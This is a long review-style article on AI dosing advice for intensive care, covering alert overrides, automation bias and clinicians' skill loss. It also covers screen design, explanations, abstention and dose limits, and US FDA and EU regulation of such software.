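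*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of warnings about drug interactions. About 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the warnings are minor. Of every 100 warnings, then, staff rightly dismiss about 76, wrongly dismiss about 14 and heed 10. Even if all 10 deserved attention, staff would still have dismissed 14 of the 24 warnings that mattered. The system can therefore fail more than half the time it is needed, even when most overrides are appropriate. This calculation is rough because the two percentages may describe different sets of warnings.

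Dose warnings show a similar pattern. PSNet, a US patient-safety website, summarizes *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, a study of warnings that an order exceeded a drug's maximum dose. Intensive care staff overrode these warnings most often for insulin, and almost 90% of the overrides were clinically appropriate. A fixed maximum is a poor guide for insulin because the dose depends so much on the patient.

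Patients are sometimes harmed after clinicians override a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, includes an intensive care study of five types of warning. In that study, definite or possible harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones.

| Type of warning | Harm per 100 inappropriate overrides | Harm per 100 appropriate overrides |
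|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction between drugs | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Poor kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |

The direction is the same for every type, but the individual rates are uncertain. The dose figures are based on only four cases of harm. In nearly all cases in the study, the reviewers judged that something other than the drug could have caused the harm, which is common in patients this ill. Inappropriate overrides were associated with about two extra days in intensive care, but sicker patients receive more drugs and stay longer anyway.

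Harm was much rarer in an earlier study. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden warnings in intensive care, in which researchers identified seven cases of harm. Harm was more likely when staff had overridden the warning in error. The true number of cases was probably higher, because the researchers relied on old records and could easily have missed harm that nobody had written down.

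The best evidence that clinicians don't simply ignore computers is that doctors responded better when a system interrupted them with fewer warnings. The German-language review describes a multicentre study of 9,887 critically ill patients in which the system showed doctors only the drug-interaction warnings that were highly relevant in intensive care. Doctors then gave 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

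Dosing advice differs from these warnings in ways that affect how staff respond. A warning interrupts a doctor who has already decided, and following it usually means undoing something. LOGIC-Insulin recommends a dose when a nurse needs one, and nurses in the LOGIC-2 trial seldom overrode it. A vasopressor program could resemble either. If it showed a new dose for every patient every four hours, mostly within the range any competent doctor might choose, staff might soon dismiss it as readily as an interaction warning.

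### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician who no longer works out doses may get worse at it. Her own plan then becomes a weaker check on the software, and she is less able to manage when the software is unavailable. When nurses in LOGIC-2 stopped using the insulin program for hours at a time, they could manage without it because they had dosed insulin by judgement before the trial. A nurse who joined the unit five years after it adopted the program might never have dosed insulin that way.

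There is some evidence of such a loss in colonoscopy. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a 2025 multicentre observational study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues on the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. An observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, such as a heavier workload. Finding abnormal tissue on a video screen is a different skill from choosing a dose, so the study's results may not carry over to intensive care.

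None of the dosing studies described here tested whether clinicians became worse at choosing doses after using software. Some physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment reported that advice made them reconsider the patient, which may suggest the opposite effect. But the median participant finished in 18 minutes, far too short a time to lose a skill. Doctors may stop questioning recommendations after many shifts, even if the advice initially made them think more.

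Testing for a loss of skill in dosing would be fairly simple. Before introducing the software, a unit could have clinicians choose doses for a set of written cases, then repeat the exercise a year later with similar cases and without the software's advice. The test would also need a comparison unit that doesn't use the software, because staff turnover and changes in guidelines could alter the results.

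### What each error looks like on a ward

| Error | What colleagues might see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The doctor sets the recommended dose and gives no reason except the tablet | She checked it and agreed, but didn't explain |
| Failing to act without a prompt | Nobody looks for bleeding while the tablet keeps showing new noradrenaline doses | The team looked earlier and found nothing |
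| Drifting toward advice after rejecting it | The doctor calls a recommendation absurd, then raises her own dose with no new finding | The advice made her notice something she had missed |
| Refusing sound advice | One doctor refuses nearly everything, or cites a fact the software already used | The software performs badly for her patients |
| Alert fatigue | Staff close each message within a second or two and always give the same reason | Most of the messages really are irrelevant |
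| Loss of skill | Staff can't propose a dose when the software is down | They are new, or the patient is unusually difficult |

The software's own log would reveal few of these errors. Suppose the invented patient's doctor plans a dose of 0.20, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and sets the pump to 0.25. The log records an override, although the advice led her to raise the dose by 25%. If she had already planned 0.30, the log would record an acceptance, although the advice changed nothing. To tell whether the advice affected the dose, someone has to know what she planned before she looked at the tablet.

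## Designing the screen and the timing of advice

A tablet can prompt the doctor to enter her planned dose before it shows the recommendation. This gives the hospital a record of what she would have done alone, and gives her a reason to work out a dose. But it adds a few seconds to every decision, and more if she has to find the tablet's keyboard while a patient is getting worse.

### Before or after the doctor commits to a plan

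*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the two orders in diagnosis. Seventy US doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, some using it from the start and others only after recording their own answers. The groups scored 85% and 82% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's answers first did about 9% better.

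The apparent benefit of showing advice first may depend on the model being better than the doctors. The model alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for doctors who had not yet seen its answers. With software that good, anything that leads doctors to follow its advice more often will tend to raise their scores, but it would do harm if the software were worse than the doctor. A nurse using a tested insulin program therefore loses little by seeing the dose at once, while a doctor using an unproven vasopressor program has more reason to make a plan before seeing the advice.

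People who plan first can still be swayed by the advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who had already answered then improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, reports an average weight of advice of 0.51, meaning that participants moved about halfway from their own estimate to the software's. Participants seemed to give the advice more weight under time pressure, which is common in intensive care.

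A plan typed into the tablet can also influence the software. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it appears from the transcripts to have used them anyway. If the invented patient's doctor enters 0.20 and a language model then recommends 0.22, the agreement may be only weak evidence that either figure is right. The safer design calculates the recommendation first, keeps it hidden until the doctor has entered her plan, and never passes the plan to the model. An emergency button should let her see the recommendation without entering a plan, and the log should record when she uses it.

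### Helping with the reasoning or giving a verdict

A screen can also show facts that help the doctor decide, with or without a recommended dose. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, published in April 2026, examined eight kinds of on-screen information about sepsis treatment. The researchers followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed some of their members. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while treating four patients on screen. For three of the patients, the screen showed some of this information.

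| Information on the screen | What physicians did with it |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could observe |
| Features that make the patient unusual | Looked for further signs to settle a contradiction |
| Risk of death or of needing a vasopressor | Took a middling risk as a reason to try a little fluid and watch |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Chose between treatments they already had in mind |
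| How often other doctors chose a treatment | Felt reassured if it was common, and had doubts if it was rare |
| Whether most doctors chose the same treatment | Leaned toward the majority |
| The mention of a possible treatment | Considered something they might have overlooked |
| A recommended treatment | Accepted it if it fitted their assessment, and otherwise adjusted or rejected it |

Merely mentioning a treatment could have a large effect on physicians' decisions. One patient was a man in his 70s who needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every version of the software mentioned diuretics, which make the body shed fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw the software, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six who saw no software considered them.

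The researchers argue that software should support the doctor's thinking because a reliable verdict is hardest to produce in complex cases, where doctors most want help. A wrong recommendation in such a case is of little use, but an unusual test result is still worth noticing whatever the doctor decides. The review *Precision medicine in sepsis* also favours a limited role for AI. It proposes that AI should make information visible, including any disagreement with the clinician's own assessment, and that researchers should test treatment recommendations in randomised comparisons.

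The think-aloud study recorded how information influenced physicians' decisions, but not whether the decisions improved. Only five or six physicians saw each version of the software for a given patient. Some of the influence could also be harmful, because showing physicians what most doctors do can spread a bad habit that most doctors share. For a woman in her 80s, every physician who saw that most doctors had avoided vasopressors gave fluid, although fluid put her at risk of needing a ventilator.

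In the October 2026 experiment, run by several of the same researchers, a single recommendation led to significantly better choices than a list of options to avoid, but it was not significantly better than a list of options to consider or no advice. This weakens the idea that less prescriptive advice is automatically better for a doctor's reasoning. The experiment didn't test whether it helps to point out facts about the patient, such as an unusual test result, because both lists named treatments instead.

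### One dose, a range or several options

Lists of treatments can give doctors conflicting advice. One participant in the October experiment wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Another 23 participants wanted to see what to do instead of what to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting doctors open other options, but they didn't test this layout.

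Showing several options makes the most sense when they are different treatments. For the invented patient, "raise noradrenaline" and "add vasopressin" are worth comparing. Listing noradrenaline at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 mcg/kg/min would fill the screen with three versions of one option.

A range suits that kind of choice better than a single number. The AI Clinician's 0.30 stands for a band of doses from 0.22 to 0.45. The doctor's planned 0.20 looks far too low next to 0.30, but the bottom of the band is only 10% above it. Showing the band would prevent a disagreement that is mostly due to rounding. The band needs a clear label, because a doctor could easily think the program had calculated that the best dose very likely lies within it, which it has not.

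### Uncertainty and the age of the data

The number of similar patients behind a recommendation is one of the simplest measures of uncertainty to display. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the software gave no estimate for a treatment that fewer than ten of the 100 most similar patients had received. This cutoff was sensible, but it frustrated some physicians because it removed estimates for treatments they thought promising.

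A message that two treatments have similar results needs even more care. Some physicians found it reassuring, and one concluded that "you could have done anything here". But if 50 of the 100 similar patients received each treatment and 30% of one group died, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 8% or fewer of the other group died. The screen should therefore display "too few patients to tell" unless there are enough patients to rule out an important difference.

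The screen should show the values used in the calculation beside the dose, each with its time. For the invented patient, it might show a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg from two minutes ago, a lactate result from five hours ago, and a weight of 70 kg that a nurse entered on admission. No single limit on how old a value can be works for all three, because her weight may be usable for days while her blood pressure can change within minutes. If the program uses a four-hour average, the screen should show the average and the period it covers, because the doctor will otherwise compare it with the current reading on the monitor.

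In one case in the think-aloud study, the software flagged a woman's old diagnosis of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who worked without the software gave her more than a litre. The flag was useful because the physicians could check it against the scan. If the program had used the old diagnosis without displaying it, they would have seen only a cautious dose.

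### Whether to explain the recommendation

Many researchers, clinicians and regulators want software to explain its advice, partly because they hope doctors will notice when the reasons are bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested whether a simple explanation changes the doses doctors choose (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023). They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each, on a computer. For some patients the doctors saw no advice, and for others they saw the doses other doctors had given, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation. The explanation showed which of the patient's measurements had mattered most to the recommendation.

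| What doctors saw | Average change in fluid dose (mL/h) | Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are measured against the doses that doctors chose for the same patients without advice. They were statistically significant when doctors were shown the AI recommendation, with or without the explanation, but not when they were shown other doctors' doses. The explanation had no measurable additional effect. Changes in either direction count as positive in the averages, so the averages show that doctors' doses moved but not how far they moved toward the advice.

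Neither the doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. A vendor's survey showing that doctors like its explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations affect their decisions.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The recommendation alone may already have had as much influence as it could, or the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The advice also came as a single number with no range. The researchers think doctors might have followed it more closely if they had seen how certain it was, though closer adherence is an improvement only when the advice is good.

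A better reason to explain advice would be that explanations help doctors catch errors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, examined this with 19 doctors who wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated intensive care room. Each recommendation came with four explanations:

- how much better the program rated the recommended dose than the alternatives
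- how it expected the change in dose to affect the risk of death
- the five measurements that mattered most
- the three past patients who had most influenced the program

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the difference was not significant. As in the earlier experiment, doctors' ratings were misleading because they didn't match how much the doctors had looked at each explanation.

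The study was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. A more important flaw for design is that the researchers showed the same explanations with safe and unsafe advice for each patient, so a doctor who studied them closely would have found little to reveal the error. The result is evidence against relying on explanations as a safety measure, but it doesn't show that explanations exposing a faulty input would fail.

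Evidence from other fields is mixed. Festor and colleagues cite earlier studies of medical images in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, however, concludes that transparency and explanation help balance clinicians' reliance on AI. Cancer specialists usually have longer to study an explanation than a doctor adjusting noradrenaline.

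Clinicians do ask for reasons. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed fewer than ten intensive care doctors and nurses in London about the AI Clinician. One senior nurse couldn't understand why it recommended continuing a small dose of vasopressor after the patient had reached the blood pressure target. One line saying that the program is designed to improve survival, not to reach a pressure target, would have shown her where the disagreement could come from. A ranking of measurements might not have helped. The first screen should show that line, the inputs and the number of similar patients. Longer explanations can be one tap away, and they also help a hospital meet any legal requirements for transparency.

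### When to withhold advice

A program can withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, for example because very few similar patients received the treatment. The designer has to decide when the program does this and what users know about it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) treats these two choices separately. Developers often assume that doctors who get no advice will decide as they would have without the software.

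In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians treated written cases of patients struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. A program scored the likelihood of each condition. One group saw all its scores, including wrong ones. For the other group, the program hid the wrong scores and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

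| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments they missed | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message in place of wrong scores | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores stopped the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or the visible scores may have drawn their attention to other conditions. All of them had ticked a box confirming that a hidden score might or might not have indicated the condition, so a clear instruction was not enough to prevent the undertreatment. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by two points among those who had.

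The experiment probably made the method look more effective than it would be on a ward. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, whereas a program on a ward must estimate when it is wrong without knowing the diagnosis.

The same problem could arise for the invented patient if the screen showed a noradrenaline dose and left the line for vasopressin blank. Her doctor might take the blank as advice not to give vasopressin. Hiding the whole recommendation could be safer than hiding part of it. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people saw either all of the program's output or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong advice. The experiment was about wildlife conservation, so a hospital should test both versions with its own staff.

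When the program lacks a fact that someone can supply, it can ask for it instead of staying silent. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which concerns language models, distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. If the invented patient's last lactate result is 12 hours old, the screen could ask for a new one. If the program has almost no records of patients like her, another blood test won't help, and the program should leave the decision to the clinician.

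Complex cases are harder to design for, because doctors most want help with them and the software's advice on them is least reliable. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest marking these cases on the screen and presenting the advice differently. A mark is easy to add, but staff will stop noticing it if it appears for half the patients on the unit.

### Hard dose limits

A hard limit is the highest dose the software can recommend. It should restrict the software, not the doctor, who may have good reason to give a dying patient an exceptional dose. If a misplaced decimal point turned a noradrenaline dose of 0.30 mcg/kg/min into 3.0, a hard limit of 1.0 would stop the software from recommending it.

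When a calculated dose exceeds the limit, the program should show no dose and give the reason. If it instead cut a calculated dose of 3.0 to the limit of 1.0, the doctor would see a high but possible dose and no sign that the calculation had failed. A second limit, on the size of each change, would catch smaller errors; the program might prompt for a check before recommending more than double the current rate. Such limits can also block good advice. In the DOLPHIN trial of antibiotic dosing, caps on dose changes left some patients below their target.

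Limits on the dose per kilogram can't detect a wrong weight. If someone enters 170 kg for the invented patient instead of 70, the screen shows an ordinary dose of 0.30, but she receives 0.73. Comparing the new weight with earlier ones would catch the mistake. A limit on micrograms per minute might also catch it, but it would have to be high enough for patients who actually weigh 170 kg.

### Recording what the doctor did

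A button marked "accept" or "override" loses most of what a hospital needs to know. Sivaraman and colleagues found that doctors tended to accept the advice on fluid while changing the advice on vasopressors, and they recommend that future studies stop sorting decisions into "followed" and "not followed". The log should keep each drug separate and store these items:

- the doctor's plan, if she entered one before seeing the advice
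- the recommendation, and when it appeared on the screen
- the dose that the pump actually delivered
- the input values and the software version that produced the recommendation
- the reason for any large difference

The log should keep the doses themselves, because a reviewer can calculate the weight of advice from the doses but can't recover the doses from a weight such as 0.5.

The screen should require a reason only when the doctor's choice differs greatly from the software's advice, since a doctor who has to justify every small difference will soon tap the first item on the list. The list could include a faulty input, a fact missing from the record, a different treatment goal, the patient's wishes, and a decision to wait. Waiting should be a separate option because physicians in the think-aloud study often accepted a second vasopressor in principle but wanted to see the effect of fluid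 first. An ordinary log would record that as a refusal, even if the doctor started the drug an hour later.

### Faults that come with the tablet

Some errors arise in the device, even when the program calculates correctly.

| Fault | Example | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped value | A weight of 77 kg instead of 70 | Show the previous weight and ask about any change | The previous weight may also be wrong |
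| Stale data | The screen shows 0.30 after a nurse has changed the pump rate | Remove the advice when the rate changes or an input expires | The pump may not send its rate to the record |
| Wrong patient | A doctor carries the tablet to the next bed with the last patient still open | Scan the patient's wristband before showing a dose | Someone may scan a spare wristband at the desk |
| Lost connection | Laboratory results arrive but blood pressure readings have stopped | Check each source of data separately | A frozen reading may carry a new time |

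The tablet should remove outdated advice completely. If it only turns the number grey or adds a small warning, a hurried doctor can still use the old number. Age alone is a poor test of whether advice is outdated, because a nurse may change the pump rate minutes after the advice appears.

Language models create another way to mix up patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 doctors who had to answer before using the model departed from the procedure on at least one case. Their mistakes included pasting in the case without their own answers and not starting a new conversation for the next case. These doctors had seen a live demonstration and could ask for help throughout. On a ward, continuing an old conversation would leave one patient's results in the text the model uses for the next patient. Software should open a new conversation whenever the patient changes and fill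 in the patient's details from the record so that nobody has to paste them.

Transferring the dose from the tablet to the pump can also introduce an error. Suppose the tablet converts the invented patient's 0.30 mcg/kg/min to 7.4 mL an hour, assuming a syringe with 0.17 mg of noradrenaline per mL. If the syringe actually contains 0.50 mg per mL, she gets 0.88 mcg/kg/min, almost three times the intended dose. Unless the tablet reads the concentration from the pump, it should show the dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute and leave the conversion to the pump.

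## Which rules apply and who answers for the dose

Suppose the invented patient's doctor sets the pump to 0.30 mcg/kg/min because the tablet recommended it, and the patient dies. Device law determines whether the company could sell the software and what evidence it needed first. Liability law determines who has to compensate the family. US law exempts some advisory software from device rules on the grounds that a clinician can check the advice, but a clinician who could have checked it is also easier to blame for following it.

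### Four conditions for an exemption in the United States

US law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Since 2016 it has made an exception for some software that advises health professionals. The statute, which the US government publishes on govinfo, sets four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements, such as a bedside monitor.
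2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current reading of the four conditions. The guidance is not binding, and a company can take another approach if that approach satisfies the statute. But a company that reads the conditions more generously than the FDA risks enforcement action.

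### Why the vasopressor tablet is a device

A program like the AI Clinician fails the first condition because of the data it uses. The FDA counts a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but treats repeated measurements as a pattern. Its examples of regulated devices include software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the patient's record. A program that averages four hours of blood pressure readings would almost certainly count as a device too.

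If the vendor redesigned the software so that a nurse typed in one blood pressure reading, the tablet would still display a dose of 0.30. Under the guidance, such a "specific treatment output" fails the third condition. When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA exercises *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Enforcement discretion would not apply here, because the invented patient's doctor could reasonably give 0.20, 0.25 or 0.30, or add vasopressin.

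The vendor could meet the third condition by listing several treatments in order of preference, but the software would still fail the fourth. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The guidance includes a similar case, a program that uses a radiologist's report to identify whether a suspected stroke patient should start a specific drug. The program never analyses the scan itself, but it is a device because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision.

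| Version of the tablet | Main reason it is still a device |
|---|---|
| Reads the monitor and shows 0.30 | Repeated measurements, one specific dose and an urgent decision |
| Uses one typed reading and shows 0.30 | One specific dose and an urgent decision |
| Uses one typed reading and lists several treatments | An urgent decision |

The FDA has never defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The vendor might therefore argue that many vasopressor decisions are not urgent, such as reducing the dose slowly over a day as a patient recovers. The FDA's examples suggest a strict reading, though. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can benefit from enforcement discretion, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.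 *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that it isn't clear where the line falls between these two. Software that recommends a dose for the next four hours would be hard to place on the unregulated side.

### Whether urgency belongs in the test at all

The FDA cites automation bias to justify its position on urgent decisions. It reasons that people who must act quickly lack the time to consider other information, and so rely more on the computer. Its source for this is a 2004 aeronautics paper. The pathology experiment described earlier gives the idea some support, since participants seemed to give advice more weight under time pressure.

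Critics of the 2022 version of the guidance objected that the statute doesn't mention time-critical decisions. They are right about the four conditions for exemption, but the statute also lets the government bring exempt software back under device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Congress did have something like time in mind there, because officials must consider whether a professional has "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice.

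That provision can also support the critics. To use it, the government has to publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. If Congress wanted urgent software regulated through that procedure, the FDA's reading of the fourth condition lets the agency skip it. The FDA would presumably answer that a professional who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation has not been enabled to review it. That reading seems more natural when a patient is in shock, but it is weaker when the decision can wait an hour.

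### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The correction removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions so that the text matched the 6 January policy, according to the revision history in the consultancy Innolitics' transcript, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
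|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Failed the third condition, so software had to offer a list | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decision | Failed the third condition | Fails the fourth condition |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Failed the third condition | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores |
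| Explanation of the method | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

None of these changes exempts the vasopressor tablet from regulation. Covington concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software hasn't changed. The change for risk scores doesn't apply to software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, which the guidance still lists as a device.

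The change for single recommendations matters more to other products. Under the old policy, a company whose software found only one suitable treatment had to add alternatives, even poor ones, to stay outside device regulation. But the FDA has not defined when a single option is "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency could withdraw its discretion later, because it still holds that such software fails the third condition. A hospital that buys a product on this basis should ask what the vendor would do if the policy changed.

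### Fluids, antibiotics, insulin and chatbots

Software that gives similar advice can be regulated differently. In an FDA example, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt if it also lets the professional review the basis for its advice. The AI Clinician also recommends fluid, but it recommends a single dose band every four hours for patients who may be in shock.

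Software that recommends an antibiotic may be regulated differently from software that calculates its dose. The FDA's guidance lists software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic, based on symptoms and earlier treatment, as an example of enforcement discretion. The guidance has no example like AutoKinetics, which calculates a dose using readings from monitors and life-support machines. Those readings probably make it a device in the US.

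Insulin programs for intensive care are also likely to be devices, because they recommend a specific dose from repeated glucose readings and a wrong dose can do harm within hours. The FDA counts registered nurses and pharmacists as health professionals, so a nurse's use of a program doesn't by itself make it a device.

A language model is harder to classify. In the planned trial of ChatGPT-5, doctors will see a ranked list of treatments when a patient is admitted, and the model will read imaging reports instead of the images. A ranked list can meet the third condition, and a radiologist's report counts as medical information. The fourth condition is difficult to meet because many treatments on admission to intensive care are urgent and the model's written reasons may not be the real basis for its answer. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that a company might describe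 to users. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how it will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians.

Even when a decision isn't urgent, a program that learned from records needs more than a large dataset to qualify for the exemption. In another FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but the program is a device because clinicians aren't told which inputs it used, how the cases were distributed or which variables influenced the advice. A vendor who can't answer the earlier questions about training data would have trouble claiming the exemption.

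One tablet may contain several of these functions. Under the statute, as published on govinfo, the FDA may not regulate an exempt function as a device merely because it shares a product with one that isn't exempt, but the agency may consider how the exempt function affects the other. A page of sepsis guidelines could therefore stay outside the rules while the dose calculator beside it went through review. A vendor's statement that "the FDA does not regulate our platform" may be true of some screens but not the one that shows the dose.

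### What clearance establishes, and what happens when the software changes

Most devices of this kind need the FDA's permission before they can go on sale. The most common route is *clearance*, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A product with no close equivalent needs another route, and one in the highest risk class generally needs full approval. A learned vasopressor policy would probably have no close equivalent.

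The FDA has cleared Glucommander, one insulin-dosing program for hospital patients, made by the US company Glytec. Clearance lets the company sell the program for the use it described. It doesn't establish that patients live longer with the program, or that it doses insulin better than a hospital's own nurses. The LOGIC-2 trial compared a different program with nurses, and the results varied a good deal among three hospitals. A buyer should treat clearance as a minimum requirement and ask separately for trial results.

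Changes after clearance are a particular problem for software that learns from data. Most such programs stay unchanged while in use on the ward, until the developers replace them with a version trained on newer records. If each replacement needed a new application for clearance, the company might leave an outdated version in use.

US law lets a company submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and the results each new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Retraining the vasopressor program on a new year's records might fit such a plan, if the new version passed the same tests. Letting the program control the pump would not fit, because that is a different use.

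If the company's test under the plan is a higher score on old records, a version with the timing error that Tang and colleagues found could pass. A hospital should ask to see the tests as well as the authorisation, and should ask whether the company will tell it before a new version arrives.

### Europe classifies the software by the harm it could do

The EU has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Its guidance on software, which the trade association Pharma Deutschland reproduces, includes an example close to the vasopressor tablet. A program within an electronic record that analyses a patient's data and recommends therapy to professionals counts as medical device software, whereas software that only stores, transmits or searches for data does not. The European Commission announced the current edition in June 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*).

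Devices fall into four classes of increasing risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Above class I, an independent body generally has to assess the software or its maker before it can go on sale. Under Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation, software whose information clinicians use for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa, with two exceptions:

- It is in class III if those decisions may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.
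- It is in class IIb if they may cause a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention.

Under the guidance, the software's class depends on what could happen if its information were wrong. For the invented patient, a recommendation of 3.0 instead of 0.30 could kill her, so class III seems the best fit. A vendor might argue for class IIb because noradrenaline wears off quickly, staff watch the monitor, and a hard limit would block the worst errors, so the likely result of a mistake is serious but reversible. This argument has some force for a program with tight limits. It is weaker if it relies mainly on the doctor to notice the mistake, because Rule 11 already assumes that a person makes the decision using the software's information.

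The guidance also refers to an international table that combines the patient's condition with how much the software's information matters to the decision. This gives a company a reason to understate its software's role. A vendor might tell the regulator that its software merely "informs" clinicians, but tell hospitals that it chooses better doses than doctors do. A buyer can check for this inconsistency by comparing the sales material with the *intended purpose*, the maker's formal description of what the device is for.

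If the tablet sends its dose directly to the pump, another rule applies. According to Pharma Deutschland's copy of the guidance, software that has its own medical purpose and drives a device can't be in a lower class than that device. When several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. In one example, software that analyses images of possible skin cancers is in class III, although the scanner it controls is in class IIa.

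| What the tablet does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Displays stored results unchanged | Generally not a device | Generally not device software |
| Lists guideline treatments for a patient with a slow-moving illness | Can be exempt | Device software, with a class that depends on the possible harm |
| Recommends noradrenaline at 0.30 in shock | Device | Device software, probably class III |
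| Sets the pump to 0.30 itself | Device | Device software, in at least the pump's class |

The US and EU differ most in the second row, where a clear explanation can take the product out of device regulation in the US but not in the EU. The result for the vasopressor tablet is much the same in both, in the US because the doctor has too little time to check the dose and in the EU because a wrong dose could kill.

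### The AI Act applies to medical devices from August 2028

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. These duties were due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027, but a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm CMS and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL both give the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028. Accounts of the law also mention 2 December 2027, which is the date for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

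The medical device regulation already applies to the vasopressor tablet, although the AI Act's additional requirements are postponed until 2028. Those requirements include automatic logging and human oversight. Under Article 14, a company has to design its system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it. Hospitals have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

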